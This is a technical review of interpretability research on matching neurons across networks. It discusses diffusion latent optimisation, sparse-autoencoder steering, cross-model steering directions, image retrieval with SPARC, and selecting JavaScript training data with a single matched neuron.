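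*Rosetta Neurons* reports that its method didn't work on diffusion models, including latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. The paper doesn't say which layers or denoising steps were tried. It conjectures that the noisy image entering each step determines the result more than any single neuron does. Neurons would then mostly improve or edit what is already there, so the model would be less likely to have a neuron dedicated to, say, noses.

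The input to a step shows what they have in mind. In many recent models, including those in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), the input at noise level t is

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε,

where x₀ is the finished image (usually in compressed form), ε is random noise, and t falls from 1 to 0. At t = 0.2, the image has four times the weight of the noise, so most of the layout is already settled. A GAN has no partly finished picture to work from.

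Matching neurons in a multi-step model also requires choosing which activation maps to correlate, because each neuron produces a new map every time the network runs. That 2026 study samples Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in 40 steps, and guided sampling runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, so each neuron can have 80 maps for one image.

The conjecture has a weak point, because neurons that depend on the input can still match. A classifier's neurons depend entirely on the input image, and some of them match neurons in other networks. Recognising a snout may also help a network remove noise from a picture of a dog. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tested what one diffusion model's activations contain, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers added noise to labelled photographs, ran the model once on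 each, and trained a simple classifier to predict the class from the activations. Its accuracy exceeded 80% at low noise levels, compared with 10% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about the class, but this test doesn't show that single neurons hold it.

Researchers could use the same trick to test the conjecture directly. A multi-step diffusion model can take in the same photographs as a classifier, with noise added, so researchers could match neurons separately at each noise level. If few neurons matched even at low noise, where the class is easy to read from the activations, the conjecture would look much stronger.

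*Cones* (2023) identified small clusters of "concept neurons" for particular subjects in a text-to-image diffusion model, and combined several clusters to put several subjects in one picture. But these neurons appear to be individual weights, since the method stores a list of their positions instead of new parameter values. They also belong to a single model, so the result doesn't show that any neuron has a counterpart in another model.

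### What the matches in one-step models change

Dravid and colleagues later found matches between discriminative models and one-step diffusion transformers from the pMF, Sana and FLUX.2 families. These matches fit the 2023 conjecture, since a one-step model has no partly finished picture to edit. They don't confirm it, because the newer study used different architectures and many more images, and it didn't match any multi-step models. A fairer test would compare a one-step model with the multi-step model it learned to imitate, using the same images for both.

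Dravid and colleagues counted and described these neurons but did not steer images with them, so the matches also don't show that the neurons are useful for steering.

### Why many steps make latent optimisation harder

Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, introduced a method called DOODL, which optimises a diffusion model's starting noise. With 50 steps, the final image is

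x₀ = f₁(f₂(… f₅₀(x₅₀) …)),

where x₅₀ is the starting noise and each f is one denoising step. To find out how a change in the noise affects the image, the computer multiplies together the effects of all 50 steps. If every step made the gradient 10% larger, it would end up 117 times as large. If every step made it 10% smaller, only about 0.5% would be left.

The calculation also requires the network's activations from every step. Wallace and colleagues put the memory required for 50 steps at nearly a terabyte for the leading models of the time, or about 20 gigabytes per step. Storing fewer activations and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes longer. They instead used EDICT, a sampler that updates two linked copies of the noisy image in a way the computer can exactly undo, which lets it recover earlier states as needed.

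They claim this saves memory without losing speed. But *DITTO* (2024), which optimises the starting noise of a music generator, calculates that relying fully on the inverse steps would multiply the number of network runs by six. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) also describes the existing memory-saving methods as computationally demanding, and replaces the full gradient with a shortcut that needs less computation. Researchers still optimise through the whole chain for some purposes. *DiLO* (2026) does so to reconstruct unknown quantities from measurements, using a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same result.

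The search may also produce noise unlike any the model saw in training. A 512 by 512 image in Stable Diffusion typically starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers. The length of this vector is almost always between 126 and 130, because the random variations in so many numbers nearly cancel out. The GAN method's penalty on the size of the latent code would pull the length towards zero, where the model was never trained to generate images. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the noise to its original length after every update.

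A vector can have the right length and still look nothing like random noise. For example, a vector with every entry equal to 1 has a length of exactly 128. Wallace and colleagues also limit the size of each update and add a little fresh noise, which should help.

### What a one-step generator removes

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) optimised the starting noise of one-step text-to-image models to maximise a weighted sum of scores from several reward models. These networks, which included CLIP, are trained to predict how much people will like an image or how well it fits its prompt. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it avoids the long chain of steps over which it could explode or vanish.

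Fifty updates took 20 to 50 seconds per image. Eyring and colleagues report 10 minutes for DOODL and 40 minutes for another multi-step method. On two tests of how well images follow complex prompts, noise optimisation raised some scores by more than 20%. In their user studies, people preferred the optimised images nearly twice as often as those from SDXL, a larger multi-step version of Stable Diffusion.

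A single step doesn't remove the danger of unusual noise. Eyring and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective,

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2,

where d is the number of entries in the noise ε and ‖ε‖ is its length. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), which is almost exactly 128 for 16,384 entries. They also stop after a small number of updates, because a longer search may find images that score well with the reward models but look bad to people. In one demonstration, they searched for as much of one colour as possible. The car in the picture changed colour first and then the background began to change, but the image didn't collapse into a plain block of colour.

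### The GAN objective for a one-step model

These results suggest how to rewrite the GAN search for a one-step diffusion model. What follows is a proposal that seems to be untested. Choose a prompt or class label and keep it fixed. Then look for the starting noise ε that minimises

−L_act(ε, I) − αK(ε),

L_act(ε, I) = average over pairs (j, k) of (1/m²) Σₓ gⱼ(x)dₖ(x).

Here dₖ(x) is the activation of discriminative neuron k at position x of the input image I, and gⱼ(x) is the activation of the generator neuron matched to it. Both are standardised with the means and standard deviations from the matching stage. The maps are resized to a common grid with m² positions, and α sets the weight of the noise term. The search then proceeds as it did for GANs.

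There are two changes from the GAN version. K replaces the penalty on large latent codes, and dividing by m² stops pairs with larger maps from counting for more. It would probably be worth making a third change, to remove the reward for overshooting the target. We could instead minimise the average of

(gⱼ(x) − r × dₖ(x))²,

where r is the correlation between the two neurons. If r is 0.6 and the discriminative neuron is 4 standard deviations above its mean, the best linear prediction for its partner is 2.4. The search would aim for that value instead of pushing the neuron as high as possible.

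Running time shouldn't be a serious obstacle. At ReNO's speed, the 500 updates of the GAN search would take about 3 to 8 minutes, similar to the time reported for GANs. The search also wouldn't need to run any reward models.

Changing the noise may not control the matched neurons at all, which is a more serious concern. Dravid and colleagues spread their generated images evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two neurons may correlate over such a set mainly because both are active for dogs and inactive for cars, a difference that comes from the class label. If we fix the label to "dog" and change only the noise, both neurons might stay active regardless. Researchers could check this without steering anything, by recalculating the correlations among images of the same class. They could then try steering the neurons that still correlate first.

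### Guiding diffusion with another network's features

The nearest tested methods don't use neurons matched across networks. The most direct alternative is to pass the generated image to a second network and adjust the generator's input until that network gives the desired output, as Nguyen and colleagues did with an earlier generator.

In ordinary classifier guidance, the second network's gradient adjusts the image at every denoising step. The second network usually doesn't work well on very noisy images, so the diffusion model first roughly estimates the final image in a single step. At high noise, this estimate may be quite different from the final image. Wallace and colleagues instead calculate the gradient from the final image itself and use it to change the starting noise.

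They tested both approaches with CLIP as the guide, on two sets of difficult prompts. DOODL's CLIP scores were 3.1% and 2.6% higher than those of ordinary guidance. They used one version of CLIP for guidance and another for scoring, which reduces the risk that images score well only because of the guide's errors, though the two versions had overlapping training data. On one of the sets, people also judged DOODL's images to fit the prompt 11.3% more often than those from unguided Stable Diffusion.

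A second experiment used classifiers that could distinguish similar bird species, dog breeds or aircraft models to help Stable Diffusion draw those it drew badly. The table gives the change in FID relative to Stable Diffusion without guidance. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Images | DOODL | Ordinary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −3.2% | +6.1% |
| Dogs | −5.3% | +0.27% |
| Aircraft | −0.4% | +13.7% |

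The improvements are modest, and for aircraft DOODL mostly just avoided making the results worse. This kind of guidance is still a hard baseline for matched neurons to beat, because it works with any network that takes the finished image as input.

*Match-and-Fuse* (Feingold, Kaduri and Dekel, 2025) matches points in different images rather than neurons. It generates sets of pictures in which a shared object should look the same throughout. The method finds corresponding points in the source pictures, then makes the features of FLUX, a diffusion transformer, more alike at those points. It scored 0.80 on a measure of consistency, compared with 0.57 to 0.72 for four other systems, and removing any one of three components reduced the score to between 0.75 and 0.78. The method uses gradients only for small corrections, because relying on them more would take a lot of computation and might push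 the noisy images outside the range the model can handle. The GAN-style search proposed above would also risk pushing images outside that range.

### Steering few-step models with sparse autoencoders

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one to four steps. They chose the four transformer blocks with the most influence on the image, and trained a dictionary for each. To steer the model, they add a dictionary entry f to what a block contributes at position (i, j):

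new update = old update + A(i, j) × f,

where A sets the strength at each position, and a negative value removes the feature. This is closer to overwriting neurons in *GAN Dissection* than to latent optimisation, because it changes the activations directly and needs no search.

Their main test transferred features between two images made from the same starting noise but with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". A segmentation model found the relevant region in each image. The researchers removed features of the bunny from its region and added features of the pig, choosing those whose activity differed most. A good edit brings the image closer to the new description, as measured by CLIP, while changing as little of the original as possible, as measured by LPIPS. They repeated this on 296 pairs of prompts covering nine kinds of edit.

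Dictionary entries gave a better trade-off than single neurons for every kind of edit except deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved somewhere else. They also did better than adding and subtracting the whole block's activations, although that simpler method was very effective. Single neurons could also produce a fair range of edits. The researchers selected neurons from 51,200 in each block and did not check whether any had matches in other networks. Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons tend to be more selective than others, so they might work better for steering, but testing this would require repeating the comparison with them.

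Surkov and colleagues trained the dictionaries on single-step images, and the same entries also worked in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL. This transfer is useful, but SDXL Turbo was trained to imitate SDXL rather than independently, so we should expect the two to have more in common than a generator and a classifier would. The result also bears on the 2023 conjecture. Every step of a multi-step model receives a noisy image, but that image doesn't override everything else, since features inside the model can still visibly change the picture. However, these features were directions in a block's output, so single neurons might still have little influence of their own.

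*Concept Steerers* (2025) transfers more easily between generators because it works on the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator. Many generators use one of a few text encoders, so a sparse autoencoder trained on one encoder can steer any generator that uses it. This requires no matching either, since those generators share the same encoder.

### Prompting a generator with a neuron's description

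A text-to-image model can also test whether a neuron's name is right. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a classifier's neuron in words and give the description to Stable Diffusion as a prompt. They then run the classifier on the generated images and see whether the neuron responds:

1. Keep neurons whose activation is usually low but occasionally very high, and collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
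2. Crop the images to the active region, sort the crops into groups, and use CLIP to choose the two best descriptions for each group.
3. Generate images from each description, and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real images do. This share is the activation rate.

The images that most activated one neuron in a ResNet-18 suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so only the second was a good description. The same approach could supply the pictures needed to test the tongue neuron in *Rosetta Neurons*.

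In a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Part of this difference arises because the researchers discarded descriptions with below-average activation rates and averaged the rest, which was bound to raise the figure. Without this filter, the average was 72.9%, which is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect, though the method had still selected which neurons to describe. Generating new images for the descriptions that passed the filter would show how much of the remaining gain is real.

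The method needs a generator that can produce the right kind of image. For a classifier trained on satellite pictures, the average activation rate fell to 75.5%, and the generated images looked quite different from real aerial views. The method also doesn't use matched neurons, because only the description and the images link the generator to the classifier. It would still be a good way to test a matched pair, since images generated from a correct description should activate both neurons.

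### Carrying a steering direction between language models

Language models are often easier to steer with a direction than with a single neuron. To make a model write more formally, for example, we can average its activations in one layer over formal texts, subtract the average over informal texts, and add the difference v to the residual stream as the model writes.

To use this direction, v, in a second model, we need a map from the first model's activations to the second's. We run the same texts through both models, record activations a in the first and b in the second, and fit a linear map, Wa + c, that predicts b from a. The direction for the second model is Wv. The constant c cancels because v is the difference between two averages.

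The map doesn't require neurons in the two models to correspond. It would transfer a direction between networks A and B in the earlier example, even though their neurons don't match. As with the linear map between a classifier and StyleGAN-XL, a successful transfer shows only that the two layers share information.

Such a transfer can also look more impressive than it is if the texts used to fit the map include the formal and informal examples. We could then have calculated the direction in the second model from those texts, without any transfer. A stronger test would be to fit the map on unrelated text, then compare the transferred direction with one calculated directly in the second model and with a random direction of the same length.

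A learned map is probably the better choice for the residual stream, because De Varda and colleagues aligned models there much better with a rotation than by pairing coordinates. Matching is more promising for MLP neurons. One could raise the activation of a neuron in one model and of its match in another, and see whether both models' predictions change in the same way.

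## Retrieving images and selecting data with matched units

Matched neurons might help find existing images as well as steer the generation of new ones. If two networks each have a neuron for snouts, we could describe a photograph with one network and search for similar photographs in a collection that only the other has processed. *Rosetta Neurons* named image retrieval as a possible future use but did not test it. No later study seems to have tested it with matched neurons either, whether the query is a photograph or an image made by optimising a latent code. The nearest evidence comes from searches with shared dictionaries and from an experiment that used one matched neuron to select training data for a language model.

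### How the search would work

Suppose network A describes the query and network B describes the gallery, which is the collection we want to search.

1. Run a set of reference images through both networks and find the matched pairs of neurons. Average each neuron's activation map over its positions, and record the mean and standard deviation of these averages.
2. Run the query through A. For each matched neuron, take the average activation, subtract the neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
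3. Do the same for every gallery image, using the partner neurons in B.
4. Rank the gallery images by the cosine similarity between their standardised values and the query's.

This example uses three matched pairs of neurons, for snouts, grass and the colour red. In A, their mean activations are 1, 20 and 1, with standard deviations of 1, 10 and 1. In B, the means are 2, 3 and 2, with standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1. The query image shows a dog indoors with a red collar. Each table cell gives the raw activation, then the standardised one.

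| Pair | Query (A) | Dog on a sofa (B) | Empty lawn (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 3 → 2 | 6 → 2 | 0 → −1 |
| Grass | 10 → −1 | 2 → −1 | 5 → 2 |
| Red | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

The dog on the sofa scores (2×2 + 1×1 + 0)/(√6 × √5), or 0.91, and the lawn scores −0.73. With the raw activations, the lawn would score higher, 0.94 against 0.60, because A's grass neuron takes large values even when an image contains little grass. The calculation also shows why the dog on the sofa scores high, since 4 of the 5 points in the numerator come from the snout and 1 comes from the lack of grass in both pictures.

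A rough calculation shows how many pairs such a search might need. Suppose the pairs are independent, their values follow bell curves, and each neuron correlates at 0.6 with its partner. With 50 pairs, the right image would typically score 4.2 standard deviations above the average for unrelated images. In a gallery of 100,000, the highest-scoring unrelated image would reach about 4.4, so the right image would come first a little under half the time. With 100 pairs, it would score about 6 and nearly always come first. Real neurons overlap in what they respond to, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 independent ones. If six respond to faces, faces also count six times in the score, so it would make sense to average those six neurons first.

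When no suitable photograph exists to use as a query, we could choose a pattern of activations, use latent optimisation to generate an image that fits it, and search with that image. But we could also score the gallery directly against the chosen pattern, so the generated image would mainly help a person check that the pattern represents what they intended.

### Image and caption retrieval with SPARC

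Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested this kind of search with the entries of SPARC's shared dictionary instead of neurons. They used the code from one stream as the query and searched among the codes from another stream. They measured recall at 1, the share of queries for which the counterpart from the same photograph ranks first. They ran the test on Open Images and on MS-COCO, a set of photographs with short captions. The table also gives results for SPARC without Global TopK, the rule that makes every stream use the same entries.

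| Query and gallery | Open Images, SPARC | Open Images, without Global TopK | MS-COCO, SPARC | MS-COCO, without Global TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP image to DINOv2 | 35.2% | 36.6% | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| DINOv2 to CLIP image | 28.4% | 30.2% | 71.6% | 71.4% |
| CLIP image to caption | 3.4% | 1.1% | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| Caption to CLIP image | 3.1% | 1.0% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| DINOv2 to caption | 2.1% | 0.9% | 34.7% | 30.1% |
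| Caption to DINOv2 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 32.5% | 26.1% |

The searches between DINOv2 and captions are the most interesting, because DINOv2 was trained without text. On MS-COCO, SPARC found the right caption for about a third of the images encoded with DINOv2. The scores on Open Images are much lower, but its test set has over 110,000 images, compared with 5,000 in the MS-COCO validation set. The two experiments also used different versions of CLIP and DINOv2.

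Recall at 1 also counts many reasonable answers as failures. For one photograph of a room with two beds, the top five captions all described bedrooms, but none was the photograph's own caption. Open Images captions tend to be generic lists of what is visible, so several may fit a picture equally well. Counting how many labels the query shares with each result would be a fairer measure.

But the generic captions explain only part of the shortfall. Retrieval with CLIP's original vectors, without any dictionary, found the right caption for 9.8% of the Open Images photographs and the right photograph for 7.7% of the captions. So SPARC kept only 35% to 40% of CLIP's accuracy on a task CLIP was trained for.

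The table also shows that good retrieval doesn't require the high alignment score that Global TopK produces. Without Global TopK, the score was 0.26 instead of 0.80, yet searches between the two image networks on Open Images were slightly more accurate. The version with Global TopK but no cross-reconstruction had a score of 0.73 but found the right image only 8% to 17% of the time. The mismatch between score and accuracy may be partly because the score averages over all pairs of streams, including those with captions. Without Global TopK, 45% of entries were dead for captions, but only 17% for CLIP images and 2% for DINOv2, so the two image networks may have been much better aligned than the average suggests.

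### Does a query need every stream?

Global TopK needs scores from all three streams. This is a problem for a real search, because someone who types a caption doesn't yet have the matching photograph.

It could also distort a test, through the same leak that may have helped SPARC's reconstructions. If the researchers encoded each test photograph together with its caption, the two codes would use the same 64 entries, whereas two unrelated random choices of 64 would share half an entry on average. The right answer could then stand out because of how the codes were made, even if the networks had little else in common.

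The description of the method doesn't make clear which encoding produced the scores in the table, but the scores are some evidence against joint encoding. If the encoding had been joint, the shared set of entries should have made the right caption easy to find with Global TopK alone, yet searches with CLIP images returned it only 1% of the time on Open Images.

In a separate demonstration, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues searched with captions they had written themselves, such as "Black cat", without a paired photograph. A caption alone must therefore be enough to form a query, presumably by applying TopK to the caption's own scores. They showed the retrieved images but did not measure accuracy. Repeating the main test with each stream encoded separately would show how well SPARC works in a real search.

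### Finding named objects with DINOv2

A shared code can also show where an object is in an image. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues encoded the object's name with CLIP's text encoder and the image with DINOv2, then took the dot product of the two codes. They used an existing attribution method to trace this value back through DINOv2 to the parts of the image that contributed most, which produced a heat map for the named object.

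SPARC was trained on Open Images, and the heat maps were scored on MS-COCO by their average intersection over union with hand-drawn object outlines.

| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| DETR, a specialised object detector | 0.305 |
| CLIP's original vectors | 0.157 |
| SPARC with DINOv2 | 0.143 |
| SPARC with DINOv2, without Global TopK | 0.129 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder with DINOv2 | 0.100 |

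SPARC's average score nearly matches CLIP's, but it may hide how little the text affects SPARC's heat maps. The maps for the wall, lamps and pillows in a picture of a bedroom were almost identical and all centred on the bed. For trees, grass or rocks, SPARC's heat maps tended to highlight the animal in the foreground, while CLIP's shifted towards the background. A heat map that always marks the main object would score fairly well on photographs in which the named object is the main one. The universal autoencoder of Thasarathan and colleagues gives some idea of how well, since it scored 0.100 despite reconstructing DINOv2's activations poorly. The missing control is to run SPARC with the wrong object names, because only the difference in score between the right and wrong names would measure how much the text guides the heat maps.

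A second version used only the entries that were often active for the named object. It scored 0.137 with DINOv2. Its practical advantage is that the heat map is usually blank when the object is absent, because the object's entries are inactive. This fails for common objects because the researchers' labelling procedure assigned over 500 entries to "person" and nearly 300 to "car", and some of these were active in pictures with no people or cars.

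### Selecting JavaScript with one neuron

In the most direct test of a matched neuron's usefulness, Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron in the language model Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages, then trained GPT-2 1.5B on the selected data.

The researchers chose the neuron before looking at the test data. A language model had labelled each neuron based on the 20 passages from the Pile that activated it most. Among the neurons with a match in OPT-6.7B and a label related to JavaScript, they took the one with the highest average standardised activation on its top passages. They used the same rule to choose a comparison neuron from the unmatched neurons in the same layer.

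The test data came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP. The researchers averaged the neuron's activation over the tokens in each function and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion. F1 combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of the JavaScript that was found. The two shares are nearly equal because the selection and the JavaScript portion are about the same size, so an F1 of 0.98 means about 98% of the selection was JavaScript.

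GPT-2 then trained for one pass over each selection, updating only a small set of added weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions were on JavaScript functions held back for testing. A perplexity of 3 equals the uncertainty of choosing between three equally likely tokens.

| Selection method | F1 | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
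| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 score is the stronger result. JavaScript makes up about 6% of the tokens, so random selection scores 0.06. Selecting with one neuron scored 0.98 on a collection that was not used to choose that neuron.

Perplexity is less sensitive to the quality of the selection, so it can come close to that of the true labels without a nearly perfect selection. Random code alone gave 84% of the improvement that the true labels gave. The unmatched neuron's selection was only about 9% JavaScript, yet it closed 62% of the remaining gap. The neuron often selected PHP, which shares some syntax with JavaScript.

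The comparison used one matched neuron and one unmatched neuron on a single language, JavaScript. It shows that a matched neuron can be an excellent filter, but it is too small to show that matched neurons are generally better filters than unmatched ones. The unmatched neuron may have had a poor label, and JavaScript may be unusually easy to detect because its keywords and punctuation are distinctive. A fairer comparison would test dozens of matched and unmatched neurons on many subjects and report the spread of F1 scores.

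SPARC gives some reason to expect worse results elsewhere. For each of 432 Open Images labels, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found the dictionary entry that best predicted whether an image had the label. With equal numbers of images with and without the label, the average loss was about 0.54 for CLIP images and DINOv2, compared with 0.69 for guessing. That is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 58% instead of 50%. The labels are incomplete and the test didn't account for how strongly each entry was active, but most concepts evidently lacked an entry as reliable as the JavaScript neuron.

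The experiment also set the filter's selection size to match the amount of JavaScript in the collection. Someone searching an unlabelled collection wouldn't know that amount, and selecting twice as much would make at least half the selection wrong. A simple classifier trained on a few hundred labelled functions would be a useful baseline, since it might do equally well without running a model with 6.9 billion parameters over the whole collection.

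Matching only helped to choose the neuron, because the filtering did not use its partner in OPT-6.7B. Using the partner to select from the same collection would be a simple next step. If it also scored close to 0.98, that would be good evidence that the two neurons are interchangeable for this purpose.

### When to align whole embeddings instead

Most retrieval systems compare whole embeddings, the vectors that networks use to describe their inputs. CLIP embeds images and captions in the same space, so they can be compared directly. For two networks trained separately, we can fit a linear map from one embedding space to the other, as is done for steering directions in language models. We then use the map to predict the query's embedding in the second space and rank the gallery images by their similarity to it.

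One-to-one matching is the most restricted map of this kind, so an unrestricted map between the same two layers can always fit the paired images at least as well. With enough paired images, it should also do better on new ones. But it has many weights, so it may overfit when paired images are scarce. For example, a map from the larger DINOv2 vectors used with SPARC, which have 1,024 numbers, to CLIP's vectors, which have 768, has 786,432 weights.

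We don't know how much less accurate matched neurons would be than such a map. The closest comparison is SPARC's drop from 9.8% to 3.4% on captions, but that is between a dictionary and vectors that CLIP was trained to align. For searches between DINOv2 and CLIP images, where SPARC did best, the right baseline would be a linear map fitted to the same training images.

If only the ranking matters, as when looking for duplicate photographs, there is little reason to accept any loss from using individual units. They are worth using when someone needs to inspect or change the reasons for a result. In the earlier example, a person who wants dogs in any setting could drop the grass pair from the query. A whole embedding has no single number for grass, so the person would first have to find the direction that represents it, usually from labelled examples. Units also suit cases like the JavaScript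 filter, where the only criterion is one concept.

This only works if the units mean what their names suggest. For CLIP images and DINOv2, about 80% of the ten images that most activated a SPARC entry shared a label, compared with 53% of all the images that activated it. An entry called "cat" may therefore explain a strong match well but be misleading for a weak one. A search could instead rank images by their whole embeddings and use matched units only to explain the top results. This would keep the accuracy and rely on the units mainly where they are strongly active.
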